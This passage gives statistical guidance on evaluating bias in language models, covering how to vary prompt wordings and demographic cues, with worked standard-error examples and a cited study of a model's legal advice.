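More answers to the same prompt can't remove the effect of its wording. Suppose a bias score has a standard deviation of 3 points between wordings and 1.5 points between repeated rounds with one wording. Fifty rounds with one wording give a standard error of √(3² + 1.5²/50) = 3.0 points. Ten wordings with five rounds each also take fifty rounds, but reduce the standard error to √(3²/10 + 1.5²/50) = 0.97 points. Each wording should appear with and without the debiasing instruction, so that researchers can compare the two scores for each wording.

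The choice of cue for a person's group can even reverse the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit descriptions such as "a Black male". When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. Three lists of names gave almost identical response patterns (average correlation 0.99), but dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49 on average. Adding more names would therefore make the estimate more precise without showing whether it holds for other cues. A prompt-based comparison needs to use several types of cue and report the results for each separately.

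If a method fine-tunes the model, the comparison still needs runs with different training seeds. For a closed model, researchers should record the version name and the dates of the calls, because the results apply only to that version.
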